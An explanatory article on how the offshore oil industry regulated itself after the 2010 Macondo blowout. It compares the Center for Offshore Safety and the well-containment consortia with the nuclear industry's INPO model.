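# Industry self-regulation after the Macondo blowout: the Center for Offshore Safety and the nuclear industry's INPO model

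## INPO and the Commission's plan for an offshore equivalent

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, about 49 miles off Louisiana. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf. A month later, President Barack Obama set up the seven-member National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (the Commission) to find the causes and recommend reforms. In its January 2011 report, the Commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton, which cemented the well, and Transocean, which ran the rig. It concluded that those mistakes cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry. The Commission thought better regulation would not be enough, and it also wanted oil companies to regulate themselves through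 a private body that would inspect its members and hold them to account, much as the US nuclear industry had done since 1979.

### API's two roles

The oil industry already had an organisation that wrote safety standards, the American Petroleum Institute (API), which is also its trade association and main lobbyist. Companies around the world use API's technical standards, and the Department of the Interior, which oversees offshore drilling, had long adopted them as federal regulations. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the chapter of its report on the industry's own conduct, the Commission found that API's lobbying had compromised the standards. One industry representative told the Commission that API's safety standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already reach, and no longer reflected best practice. Because the government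 copied API's standards, federal rules had the same weaknesses. When BP drilled Macondo, no meaningful federal regulation covered cementing a well, testing the cement, or the negative-pressure test, a basic check that oil and gas are not leaking into the well.

API's lobbying record gave the Commission firmer evidence than the "lowest common denominator" remark, which is one insider's judgement. For years API had resisted a federal requirement for safety management programs (SEMS), which Interior imposed only after the blowout. It had also opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped to identify risks. The Commission noted too that from 2004 to 2009 offshore workers died more than four times as often, per hour worked, in US waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies operated in both. It took this as a sign that culture and regulation, rather than the inherent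 danger of drilling, explained the difference.

### How INPO works

In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside stricter ones from the government. Two months later, in December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980, every US utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined, according to the economists David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell.

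INPO is a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives. Each utility pays according to the number of reactors it owns, and the budget for 2010 was $99 million. That paid for about 400 employees, including some 60 on long-term loan from the utilities. Salaries matched the industry's, which the Commission thought important because government inspectors often know less than the people they inspect.

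In 2010, when the Commission studied it, INPO covered 104 reactors, which 26 utilities operated at 66 sites. It inspected each site every 24 months with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers who joined for that one inspection and could not come from the utility under review. An inspection took five to six weeks: two analysing data the plant had sent ahead, two on site, one writing up the findings and perhaps another reviewing them with INPO's president. On site, the team looked at both equipment and how people behaved. It watched crews handle simulated emergencies, and examined training and how the plant corrected its own mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to tick boxes. The plant then had to document how it would address each problem, and INPO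 posted the useful lessons on a private portal for the other utilities, without naming the plant.

Each inspection also produced a grade, from 1 (best) to 5. At the annual conference, INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them the grade of every site. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, another 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggered a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all conference guests, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

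This is peer accountability, in which company leaders see one another's safety results and can impose consequences for poor ones. The executive who must explain a rating of 4 controls the plant's budget, and the other executives know the business well enough to recognise a weak answer. They also have reason to care, because an accident at any plant would damage them all. Some offer to lend the struggling utility their own staff.

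Insurance adds a financial incentive to the embarrassment. Plant owners insure against on-site damage, decontamination costs and power interruptions through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer. NEIL could visit INPO's office at least once a year to read the grades, though it could not take copies, and it charged sites with top grades lower premiums. It also required its policyholders to be active members of INPO. No utility had ever left INPO, but one that did would have had to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would arrange equivalent oversight, and NEIL's board would soon have discussed ending its cover. The Commission called the financial incentive "tremendous" but gave no figure for the difference in premiums, so the value of a top grade is hard to judge. The threat of losing cover was probably the stronger incentive.

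The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is the backstop for both and inspects the plants itself. INPO met the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and told the NRC when it found serious problems at a particular plant.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

The Commission dated this authority from INPO's long dispute with Philadelphia Electric, which owned the Peach Bottom plant. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began to report pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which scheduled more inspections, met company officials and sent letters detailing its concerns. Those concerns eventually prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric then submitted a recovery plan to restart the plant, but an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan as seriously flawed. INPO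 criticised the management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

Private pressure from late 1984 onward did not fix the Peach Bottom plant, and the decisive step was a government shutdown order. INPO found the trouble, passed it on, and then denied the company the support of its peers when it wanted to restart. People in the industry concluded that INPO had "a great deal of clout", but the Commission does not mention the grades or the insurance premiums in its account of how the executives fell. The case is good evidence for self-regulation with a strong regulator behind it, but we can infer little from it about how INPO would have fared alone.

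### The evidence on safety

US nuclear plants improved a great deal after 1979. Slides from a talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compare a typical plant of the 1980s with one thirty years after INPO's founding. The capacity factor, the share of a plant's maximum possible output that it produces, rose from 63 to 91 percent. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none, and workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. In his own slides, James Ellis, a former president of INPO, gave nearly the same figures and called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

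It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused, because the regulator changed too. According to David and colleagues, the NRC inspected plants more often after Three Mile Island and demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events, and its closer monitoring led to years-long shutdowns of several plants in the late 1980s. The NRC held utilities to stricter operating standards until complaints from the industry and Congress led it, in 2000, to adopt a system based more on measured performance and risk (Energy Innovation Reform Project, 2026). There are also no non-members to compare with INPO's members, because every nuclear utility had joined by the end of 1980.

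The capacity factor is a doubtful measure of safety because it records output and reflects safety only indirectly. Even Devanney, a commentator who considers INPO far more effective than the NRC, attributes much of the rise in the 1980s to demand catching up with an industry that had built too many plants. Emergency shutdowns are a better measure, and there is some evidence that INPO reduced them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Wolak and Taylor, who looked to nuclear power for lessons in regulating banks, treat INPO as one of several reasons for the industry's success, which seems about right. INPO very likely helped, but the figures don't show by how much.

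### Secrecy, funding and Davis-Besse

INPO shows its assessments only to utility chief executives and site managers, apart from what it shares with NEIL and the NRC. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an industry-funded body can judge the industry impartially. It has also at times criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

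In December 1993 another group, Public Citizen, compared INPO's evaluations of 56 nuclear facilities with the NRC's assessments and reported many disparities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1994) responded with a detailed review of one plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio. INPO had made five findings there in January 1993, including poor teamwork when operators faced simulated events, but its executive summary mentioned only strengths. The NRC maintained that the two assessments substantially agreed. It also admitted that the responsible section chief had not read INPO's report and that it had found similar lapses at other sites. Under NRC policy, staff were to read INPO's reports but not normally cite them or follow them up unless they raised a significant safety issue, so an outsider had little chance of tracing what became of a finding.

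Davis-Besse later became an awkward case for INPO, which had given the plant its top grade. On 5 March 2002 maintenance workers found a football-sized hole in the head of the reactor vessel, where leaking coolant had corroded the steel. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described it as the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island. INPO does not publish its grades, and the public evidence for Davis-Besse's is a set of comments that Andrew Kadak, an MIT professor, wrote for his students in 2006, now available as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Davis Besse Assignment*. Kadak concluded that INPO had no effective evaluation program, since it had missed deep-seated faults in the plant's management and safety culture.

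The plant's high output helps to explain the mistake, because a plant can run very well by that measure while the condition of its reactor gets worse. It had run at 99.7 percent of capacity in 2001 and had just completed 500 days of continuous operation, according to Kadak's class *Operational Reactor Safety* (2008). Meanwhile, workers were cleaning boron deposits, a sign of leaking coolant, off the air coolers every month instead of the usual once a year.

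One plant is too little evidence to judge INPO's whole program, and the regulator did no better at Davis-Besse. The NRC had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection. *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum, 2016) points out that in April 2002 the NRC announced that the plant was among the country's top performers on the same day that it reported how badly the corrosion had cut safety margins. This is a weak defence of INPO, though, because the case for a second set of inspectors is that they will notice what the first set misses, and the plant's good record reassured both.

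### Newcomers in 2026

INPO is voluntary, and it depends on companies believing that one firm's accident would ruin them all. Every US utility with a nuclear plant still belongs, but many of the startups now designing reactors are less convinced. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) reported in April that only one of nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot program for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, thought newcomers who had never seen INPO's benefits tended to regard it as more red tape.

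The figure overstates the resistance somewhat. The supplier program had 11 members, INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies, and one of the nine, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. Most of these firms had yet to build a reactor, and insurers may push them to join INPO when they do. The gap still matters because the NRC was planning fewer inspections at the same time and relying on INPO, so it needed the new companies to be members. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive" than anything the NRC does, and justified many of the agency's changes by the strength of the industry's own safety culture.

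### Copying INPO offshore

Two INPO officials took part in the Commission's August 2010 meeting, and co-chair Bill Reilly said that any similar body for oil would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). The Commission's final report took the same position. As a warning, it cited a 2004 voluntary program in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the program four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

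Much of the Commission's argument was that one company's accident could harm the whole industry. After Macondo the government halted all deepwater drilling in the Gulf, including on rigs that had nothing to do with BP, so even the best companies suffered for the failures of others. This gave them a motive to police one another, and BP's spending on the spill suggested that the industry could afford to. The government could also make membership of a safety institute a condition of access to the outer continental shelf, where the oil belongs to the public and companies drill under federal leases. Finally, regulators could not match the industry's salaries and were unlikely ever to match its expertise, but an institute with borrowed specialists could narrow the gap.

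The Commission saw several obstacles to an offshore equivalent of INPO. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of designs, while drilling rigs move between different geologies and their technology keeps changing. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, made this point to the Commission. He was open to INPO's principles but appeared to doubt that the whole model would transfer. Michael Bromwich, the offshore regulator at the time, warned that companies might not want rivals' staff to see confidential technology during inspections. Executives would also want assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. The industry was also fragmented, ranging from global oil companies to small independent producers.

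The Commission responded to the claim that a scattered industry cannot organise by citing Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. The book describes the nuclear utilities before Three Mile Island as separate baronies, each "an island unto itself". They became cohesive after the accident, partly through INPO. This is a fair answer on fragmentation, but a weaker one on trade secrets, because oil companies bid against each other for leases, whereas the utilities of 1979 mostly served their own territories and seldom competed for customers. The Commission proposed that inspectors should protect proprietary information while still spreading safety lessons. Its list of features for the new body contained no remedy for the antitrust problem. It suggested starting with the riskiest wells because the offshore industry has far more sites than the nuclear industry if every platform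 is counted.

The features it asked for follow INPO closely, with some additions.

| Feature the Commission wanted | INPO's practice in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Chief executives create and lead the institute, with their boards' support | Board made up mainly of utility chief executives |
| Audits of safety culture and operations, by institute staff and experts on loan | Site inspection every 24 months by a mixed team |
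| Annual meeting to compare safety records, with awards for the best | Grades disclosed to all chief executives in a closed room; top plants honoured at dinner |
| Companies report audit scores to their boards and insurers | NEIL reads the grades and sets premiums by them |
| Separation from API and any other advocacy or trade group | A separate nonprofit with no lobbying role |
| Independent outside evaluation after five years | Review groups drawn from the industry |
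| Membership possibly compulsory, if the institute proves effective | Voluntary, but NEIL requires it |

The last of these was weaker than some commissioners had wanted. In December 2010, according to Insurance Journal's *White House Panel*, several of them said companies might have to join before they could drill in risky areas. Under the final recommendations, the regulator "might" require membership, but only after finding that the institute had improved safety. Membership would therefore be voluntary for the first years, and the oil industry had no insurer like NEIL to keep companies in. Such an insurer would have had little influence over a handful of the largest oil companies anyway, because they could cover their own losses from a major accident.

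The Commission insisted most firmly that the new safety body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API). It called API, as a consensus-based trade association, "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution", and wrote that the public would not believe in reform if an advocacy organisation controlled the new body. The industry nevertheless created its Center for Offshore Safety inside API in 2011.

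## The Center for Offshore Safety: how it works and how it has been judged

API's board approved the Center in March 2011, two months after the Commission's final report. The Center is based in Houston, and API and the member companies fund it, according to *Center for offshore safety*, an entry in SourceWatch, a wiki on corporate lobbying. Charlie Williams, who became executive director a year later, had worked at Shell for 40 years. He told the House Natural Resources Committee that the Center had a full-time staff, which worked with industry task groups, and a governing board of senior managers.

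API put the Center under its certification arm, arguing that this arm had separate funding and outside accreditation and that API already had the technical expertise. Critics reply that a trade association exists to promote its members' interests, and will put that ahead of pointing out their weaknesses whenever the two conflict. The National Academies, which advise the federal government on science and engineering, took this view in a 2016 report on offshore safety culture.

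*U.S. Offshore Safety Regulation Pertaining to Safety Culture*, a chapter of that National Academies report, also describes an episode that weakens the argument from expertise. Faulty cementing was the most common factor when companies lost control of wells, and in 2000 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), then the offshore regulator, asked API to write a standard for it. API issued one in May 2010, a few weeks after the Macondo blowout. The National Academies judged that the standard dealt effectively with the cementing problems behind the blowout, so API evidently had the necessary knowledge but took ten years to turn it into a standard.

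### Twenty years of voluntary safety management

The Center works mainly on Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS). In a SEMS, a company sets out how it will identify hazards, write operating procedures, control changes and keep equipment sound, among other things. MMS proposed the idea in 1991, partly in response to the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 workers. Most commenters asked MMS to hold off so that the industry could develop a voluntary approach. MMS agreed, and in 1993 API published Recommended Practice 75, a voluntary guide with 12 elements.

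MMS also ran a voluntary survey of safety performance, which gives a rough measure of how long the industry's enthusiasm lasted. The National Academies reproduced the figures:

| Year | Companies taking part | Their share of offshore oil and gas production |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 70 | 85.2% |
| 2000 | 49 | 85.0% |
| 2005 | 40 | 75.7% |
| 2009 | 17 | 47.2% |
| 2010 | 91 | 84.5% |
| 2012 | 86 | 99.4% |

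Small producers dropped out of the survey first. Between 1998 and 2000 it lost 21 companies, but the share of production it covered barely fell. Larger producers must have left later, because by 2009 the remaining companies accounted for less than half of output.

The recovery in 2010 is weak evidence of voluntary participation. The government made SEMS compulsory in October 2010, and BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2025) explains that the same body of regulations now requires every offshore operator to report its injuries and hours worked. (BSEE, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, took over safety from MMS's short-lived successor in 2011.) Operators file each year's figures the following year, so the 91 companies were most likely responding to the new requirement, though the shock of Macondo may also have contributed.

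MMS had seen the decline and tried to act on it. In 2006 it asked whether to keep SEMS voluntary, require four of its elements, or require them all. API and the Offshore Operators Committee, another industry group, wanted no change. Regulators from Norway, Australia and the Netherlands recommended requiring all the elements. MMS also suggested a pilot in which companies with outstanding records would adopt a complete SEMS in return for fewer inspections, but only one company showed interest.

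In 2009 MMS proposed to require the four elements, and the two industry groups objected again. They noted that 14 of the 33 accident investigations MMS used to justify the rule involved a loss of well control, and found it "difficult" to see how a compulsory SEMS would have changed those outcomes. According to the National Academies, most of the 14 accidents came from missing or failed management systems. The groups sent their comments in September 2009, seven months before Macondo, while the Montara well off Australia was still blowing out. The final rule of October 2010 required all 12 elements, with the first audits due by November 2013.

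### The audit chain

A second SEMS rule, in force from June 2013, introduced the third-party audit. An independent firm with accreditation must now lead each audit. The Center wrote the audit protocol, the qualifications for auditors and the requirements for accrediting their firms, and BSEE incorporated three of the Center's documents into the rule. The Center also grants the accreditation. It had accredited three firms by 2016 and five by 2022, and it is the only body that the federal government recognises for the purpose, according to Winter (2022), in *Safety first, safety always*. (Winter is a communications manager at API.)

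The operator sends BSEE the audit results and a plan to correct any deficiencies. It can also obtain a SEMS certificate under the Center's program. It doesn't have to join the Center to do any of this.

API wrote the standard that the government adopted, and its Center decides how auditors check compliance and which firms may do so. The Commission had criticised the government's dependence on API for technical standards, and that dependence now extends to auditing. The Center has real influence over every operator, including those that never joined, because it sets the standards for audits, but it doesn't make companies accountable to their peers. A commercial firm inspects its client, and the findings go to the regulator. A company with a poor audit may have to answer to BSEE, but it doesn't have to explain itself to its competitors, as a utility does at INPO, and no mutual insurer raises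 its premium.

Some experts who studied SEMS doubted that outside firms were the right auditors. In 2012 the Transportation Research Board, part of the National Academies, argued that a truly independent internal audit could achieve more because the company would still feel responsible for its own safety culture. The 2016 committee agreed. INPO's mixed teams largely avoid the choice between inside and outside auditors, since a reviewer on loan from another utility knows the work firsthand but doesn't report to the plant's managers.

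The regulator also learns less from the audits than it could. In 2016 the National Academies called the audit information that operators had sent to BSEE "minimal and insufficient" for judging whether SEMS worked. By 2023 they saw progress, but their *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) noted that a company's corrective plan does not have to address the root causes of a deficiency. BSEE had found large differences in how seriously companies took SEMS.

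Contractors are a bigger gap, because BSEE can require a SEMS only from operators. Contractors worked 84 percent of all offshore hours in 2025, based on figures in BSEE's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026). Operators must ensure that their contractors' employees are competent, and contractors can voluntarily seek the Center's certificate. But the National Academies still considered the boundary between operator and contractor a concern 13 years after Macondo, where Halliburton and Transocean were both contractors.

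### Outside assessments, 2013 to 2023

Most members of the former Commission had formed a group, Oil Spill Commission Action, to follow up their recommendations. In April 2013 the group said the Center's work on certifying auditors "holds promise", and repeated that the Center should become independent of API once it was fully operational if it was to gain wide credibility.

A National Academies committee was more critical in 2016, though it too called the Center a strong, positive step. The Center then had 13 operating companies as members, most of them large international producers. It had at first admitted only deepwater operators, with contractors as associates. It opened membership to all offshore companies in early 2015, but independent companies working in shallower water stayed out because of the cost. The committee concluded that the Center was not independent and did not represent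 all operators. It recommended that the Center leave API and that membership become a key factor in deciding whether any company, including contractors, was fit to work offshore.

This went further than the Commission, which had said only that the regulator might require membership later. The committee did not settle how to enforce membership. The government could, for example, make it a condition of new leases or inspect non-members more often, and operators could require it of their contractors. Neither the separation nor the membership requirement has happened. The Center also does not appear to have had the outside evaluation that the Commission wanted after five years. The 2016 study came at about the right time, but it examined safety culture across the industry and covered the Center in a few pages.

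In 2023 the National Academies returned to the subject in a broader study of how far the reforms since Macondo had reduced the risk of another catastrophe. They counted the Center among the improvements and put its members' share of offshore operations at more than 60 percent. Their conclusions did not repeat the call for it to leave API. They were less satisfied with safety culture. Some companies had worked on it for years, but the committee saw no industry-wide effort, and companies with strong safety cultures were not systematically helping the others. This is a serious finding against the Center, because it was set up to spread good practice and needs no power to punish anyone to do that.

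The committee could not quantify the risk of a major accident. The Center's indicators were mixed. Its two most serious categories of incident had become less frequent in 2021 after rising for some years, but injuries to individual workers seemed to drive these changes, so they were weak evidence about the risk of blowouts. BSEE's figures were inconclusive, partly because major accidents are rare. The committee therefore relied on its members' judgement to rate 15 aspects of risk management. It generally placed the industry as a whole between "concerning" and "neutral", with some companies well above that and others below. It thought the industry had improved since 2010. The Center may have contributed to this, but so may the compulsory SEMS rule, new well-control rules and better training.

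### What the Center's data leave out

Since 2013 the Center has circulated Safety Shares, one-page accounts of accidents and near misses for crews to discuss before a job. Members submit them voluntarily, and the Center removes the company's name. The Center also publishes annual statistics, the first of which covered 2013 and recorded no deaths and no losses of well control among members in the deepwater Gulf in more than 42 million hours of work, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *COS report finds US offshore operations safer, can improve* (2015).

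Russell Holmes, the Center's current director, reported similar results for 2023, with no deaths, no serious well-control incidents and half as many lifting incidents as in 2020. He credited the Safety Shares with measurable reductions in incidents, but the figures can't establish that the Safety Shares were the cause, because the same companies were also improving their SEMS under a federal rule. Holmes also said 2023 was the fourth year in a row that serious incidents fell. The National Academies dated the improvement from 2021, which is hard to reconcile with his count, though he may have been counting different incidents.

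Membership has since grown, at least by volume of work. In 2021 the Center changed its dues so that API members with offshore interests could take part at no extra cost, while other companies paid $5,000 a year. This answered the complaint about cost but weakened API's claim that the Center's funding was separate, because many companies now get access to the Center as a benefit of API membership. Members worked 55.5 million hours in 2023, about 77 percent of the total that operators reported to BSEE. The Center put its members' share of offshore activity at 78 percent for 2024.

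Some of the companies that most need to belong to the Center are still not members. Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog that reviewed the Center's report on 2024, listed several established operators among the non-members, including LLOG and W&T, as well as many small independents. Cox, which had by far the most safety violations of any operator that year, did not take part either. Only two drilling contractors were members, and Transocean was not one of them. No company that runs production platforms under contract had joined.

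The blog then compared the deaths in the Center's report with the occupational deaths in BSEE's data:

| Year | Deaths in the Center's report | Occupational deaths in BSEE's data |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 4 |
| 2021 | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 | 0 | 5 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 1 |

The Center's report thus included 3 of 12 deaths. Many of the others happened at companies outside the Center. These include all five deaths in 2022, four of which occurred in a helicopter crash on a platform's landing deck. The omission for 2024 is harder to excuse, because BSEE's *Offshore Incident Statistics* confirm one death that year, and according to the blog it occurred during work for a member.

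The Center's members did roughly three-quarters of the work and suffered perhaps a third of the deaths. They may well run safer operations, but 12 deaths are too few to prove it, especially when four came from one crash. If they do, the Center mostly serves companies that were already fairly safe. It has no power over an operator that doesn't join, however much danger that operator poses to the rest.

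The blog acknowledges that the Center has strengthened companies' SEMS and spread good practice, but criticizes its data. It calls for an independent body to collect the data, with compulsory reporting, audits of what companies submit, and public naming of the companies responsible for the most serious incidents. Naming companies publicly would go further than INPO does, and it would run into a legal problem that the National Academies described in 2023. Oil companies fear that plaintiffs or regulators will use their near-miss reports against them, and they lack the legal protections that airlines have for such reports.

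BSEE tried to address that fear with SafeOCS, a confidential reporting program run through a federal statistical agency. By 2023, companies responsible for 92 percent of offshore production were voluntarily giving it safety data, which is better participation than one would expect from the MMS survey. But because the reports are confidential, BSEE doesn't know which company sent which report, so it can't raise a problem with the company concerned, as INPO can.

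The compulsory figures cover nearly everyone. BSEE reports that injuries serious enough to keep people off work or change their duties fell from 112 in 2024 to 75 in 2025, while hours worked hardly changed. Even these data need care, because errors in the reporting system affected the figures for 2020 to 2024, which BSEE has since corrected, and some operators included COVID-19 cases up to 2022. Injury counts are also a poor guide to the danger of a blowout. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigated Macondo, partly blamed the blowout on a culture that focused on personal safety at the expense of preventing major accidents.

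### The regulator's merger in 2026

The Center's position has changed little since, and in early 2026 API still listed it among its own services. On 10 July 2026 the Interior Department merged the regulator, BSEE, with the bureau that leases offshore tracts to oil companies, forming the Marine Minerals Administration. The government had separated safety from leasing after Macondo, partly to remove a conflict of interest. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that Democrats and environmentalists objected to the merger, saying it reversed key reforms.

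The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, takes the opposite view. It attributes the disaster mainly to companies' operational failures and argues that a single bureau will waste less on duplicate management and deploy its experts better. Compulsory SEMS and the other safety rules stay in force, and royalty collection remains in a separate office. The new bureau's director must expand and modernise the inspection program and report on it within a year.

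It is too early to know whether the merger will weaken enforcement. If it does, the Center is poorly equipped to compensate, because only the regulator can enforce the findings of the audits it oversees. INPO could at least embarrass a utility in front of its peers before the NRC acted.

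## The Marine Well Containment Company: shared equipment for stopping a blowout

When the Macondo well blew out, nobody had a quick way to stop a leaking well in deep water. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the wellhead, had failed, and BP had no proven method beyond trying to close it. BP's exploration plan for the area named only one response, a relief well, which takes months to drill. BP did develop new equipment while the oil flowed, but the Commission thought some preparation would have improved the effort.

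Poor information made the work harder. The blowout preventer had a single pressure gauge, accurate only to within 400 pounds per square inch (psi), and nothing to show how far its valves had closed. Low early estimates of the flow hampered planning for the "top kill", an attempt to choke the well by pumping heavy mud into it. Neither MMS nor the Coast Guard had the expertise to supervise BP until government scientists joined them. The Commission blamed complacency, saying that companies had moved quickly into deep water without spending enough on containment and that years without a major accident had hidden the danger.

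### The company and its equipment

On 21 July 2010, almost six months before the Commission reported, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips agreed to build a shared containment system for the Gulf. They committed $1 billion to start a nonprofit, the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC). By the end of March 2011 it had ten members, including BP, each with an equal share and vote, according to slides by its chief executive, Massey (2011). Those ten had operated about 70 percent of the deepwater wells drilled in the Gulf from 2007 to 2009 (MarineLink, 2011).

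MWCC's main piece of equipment is the capping stack, a set of valves about 30 feet tall that weighs about 100 tons. A ship lowers it onto the wellhead, and the crew latches it on and closes the valves. This works only if the well below is sound. If it isn't, closing the valves can force oil out through the surrounding rock and up through the sea floor, where a cap can't stop it.

The alternative is to "cap and flow". The stack then directs the oil through pipes to ships on the surface, which collect it until a relief well plugs the leak for good. MWCC has two converted tankers for this. Each can process 50,000 barrels of liquid a day and store 700,000 barrels, or two weeks' flow at full capacity, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal (2015). Smaller tankers can take the oil ashore while the collection continues.

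The founders wanted a system that could work in up to 10,000 feet of water and collect up to 100,000 barrels a day. They wanted the equipment to be moving within 24 hours, but the full system would take weeks to start operating. An interim version, ready in February 2011, could work at 8,000 feet and handle 60,000 barrels a day.

### The cheaper system

Many smaller producers worried about the cost of MWCC and whether they would get access to it. They were more interested in a proposal from Helix Energy Solutions, a contractor that had played a major part in containing Macondo and wanted to keep the equipment it had used there ready for the next blowout. Reusing equipment was cheaper. Massey told JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, that a large part of MWCC's spending went on a specially built riser, the pipe that carries oil to the surface.

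By March 2011 the Helix Well Containment Group had 23 operators as members. It expected to be able to collect 55,000 barrels a day at 8,000 feet by 8 April, close to the capacity of MWCC's interim system, and to reach 10,000 feet that summer. BHP Billiton and Statoil belonged to both groups. The Helix group, now called HWCG, runs an annual drill in which one member plays the company with the blowout and others help it plan the response.

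Operators get access to HWCG's equipment by joining the consortium. MWCC's members have access through their shares, and a nonmember can buy access for a single well and cite the system in its application to drill, according to Maritime Professional's *MWCC Membership Grows*. In a blowout, the company operating the well stays in charge, and the containment group supplies and maintains the equipment.

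### The Commission's objections

In *Lessons Learned*, the part of its report on reforms, the Commission called both systems promising but thought their designers had prepared for little besides another Macondo. Neither system could have contained a spill like the 1979 Ixtoc blowout, also in the Gulf of Mexico, in which the rig collapsed on top of the well. Nor would either work in water deeper than 10,000 feet, though companies could already drill there.

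The Commission was probably more worried about money. Neither group had said what it would spend on research, and nothing in either group's structure guaranteed that it would keep up with new kinds of drilling. The Marine Spill Response Corporation, a nonprofit that the industry created after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, was a discouraging precedent. Companies had promised significant funds for cleanup research, partly through this nonprofit, but the Commission found that they forgot those commitments as memories of the spill faded. Responders at Macondo, 21 years later, still relied on floating barriers, skimmers and chemical dispersants.

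Some in the industry argued that more research would have made little difference, because no technology recovers more than a fraction of spilled oil. The Commission called this speculative, since nobody had invested in the research. It also noted that several promising methods emerged within months once Macondo focused attention on the problem. The government shared the blame, because Congress had never provided even half the research money it authorised in 1990.

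To prevent the same decline, the Commission proposed an independent advisory board with members from industry, environmental groups and federal, state and local government. The board would keep a containment company working on better technology even when that conflicted with its owners' short-term interests. MWCC does not appear to have set up such a board.

### Containment as a condition of drilling

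Before the Commission finished its report, the regulator told operators to show that they had access to enough containment equipment to respond promptly to a blowout. The Commission wanted more detail, including an analysis for each well showing that the equipment would fit.

Federal regulations now require something close to this for wells drilled from floating rigs or with a blowout preventer on the sea floor. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, the operator must assume that oil and gas fill the whole well and flow without restriction, then work out whether a cap could shut the well completely without oil breaking through the sea floor. If not, the operator must show that it can collect what still escapes. BSEE must approve these arrangements before it grants a drilling permit, and the operator must go back to BSEE if the well's design changes or the equipment goes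 out of service.

The rule also requires operators to test each capping stack's operation every quarter and its ability to hold pressure about twice a year, with an independent witness present. The rule sets no deadline for getting a stack to the well, but a separate rule for Arctic exploration wells requires one to arrive within 24 hours when a company drills from a mobile rig.

Permits brought the containment groups steady business. According to Offshore Engineer's *The evolution and advancement of the capping stack*, the regulator had approved 119 permits that cited MWCC's system by 31 August 2013, up from four in the spring of 2011. The main containment rule was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, in late July 2026, after BSEE had merged into the Marine Minerals Administration.

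### What the drills showed

The first full-scale test began on 24 July 2012. MWCC took a capping stack from near Houston to a site almost 200 miles offshore, lowered it through nearly 7,000 feet of water onto a simulated wellhead and pressurised it to 10,000 psi. BSEE reported one notable problem, with the mats under the unit that supplies hydraulic fluid to close the stack, and the crew worked around it. BSEE called the drill unannounced, but the companies had some warning, because the Interior Department's *Salazar Directs Deepwater Oil and Gas Containment Exercise* (2012) had said in May that MWCC would carry out a drill that summer.

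Noble Energy and the Helix group began a second drill on 30 April 2013, at a site in more than 5,000 feet of water. Bad weather kept the ship carrying the stack in port until 4 May, and it needed 36 to 40 hours to reach the site, according to BSEE's *Deepwater Containment Exercise Update, May 4, 2013* (2013). It therefore could not have arrived until early on 6 May, almost a week after the drill began. The stack passed its pressure test.

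Ten years later the regulator ordered two more drills. Many of the people with experience of the first had moved on, and the containment groups had added equipment and changed their procedures. BSEE (2023) timed both:

| Operator | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon Offshore Energy | 7 May 2023, 7 a.m. | 10 May, 10:40 p.m. | 3 days 16 hours |
| Chevron, with MWCC | 19 May 2023, 7 a.m. | 23 May, 8:45 p.m. | 4 days 14 hours |

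Each company installed a stack in about 6,000 feet of water and pressurised it to 12,500 psi. Hartley reports in *Chevron’s successful deployment of a capping stack in the Gulf of Mexico* that Chevron's site was more than 500 miles from MWCC's shore base.

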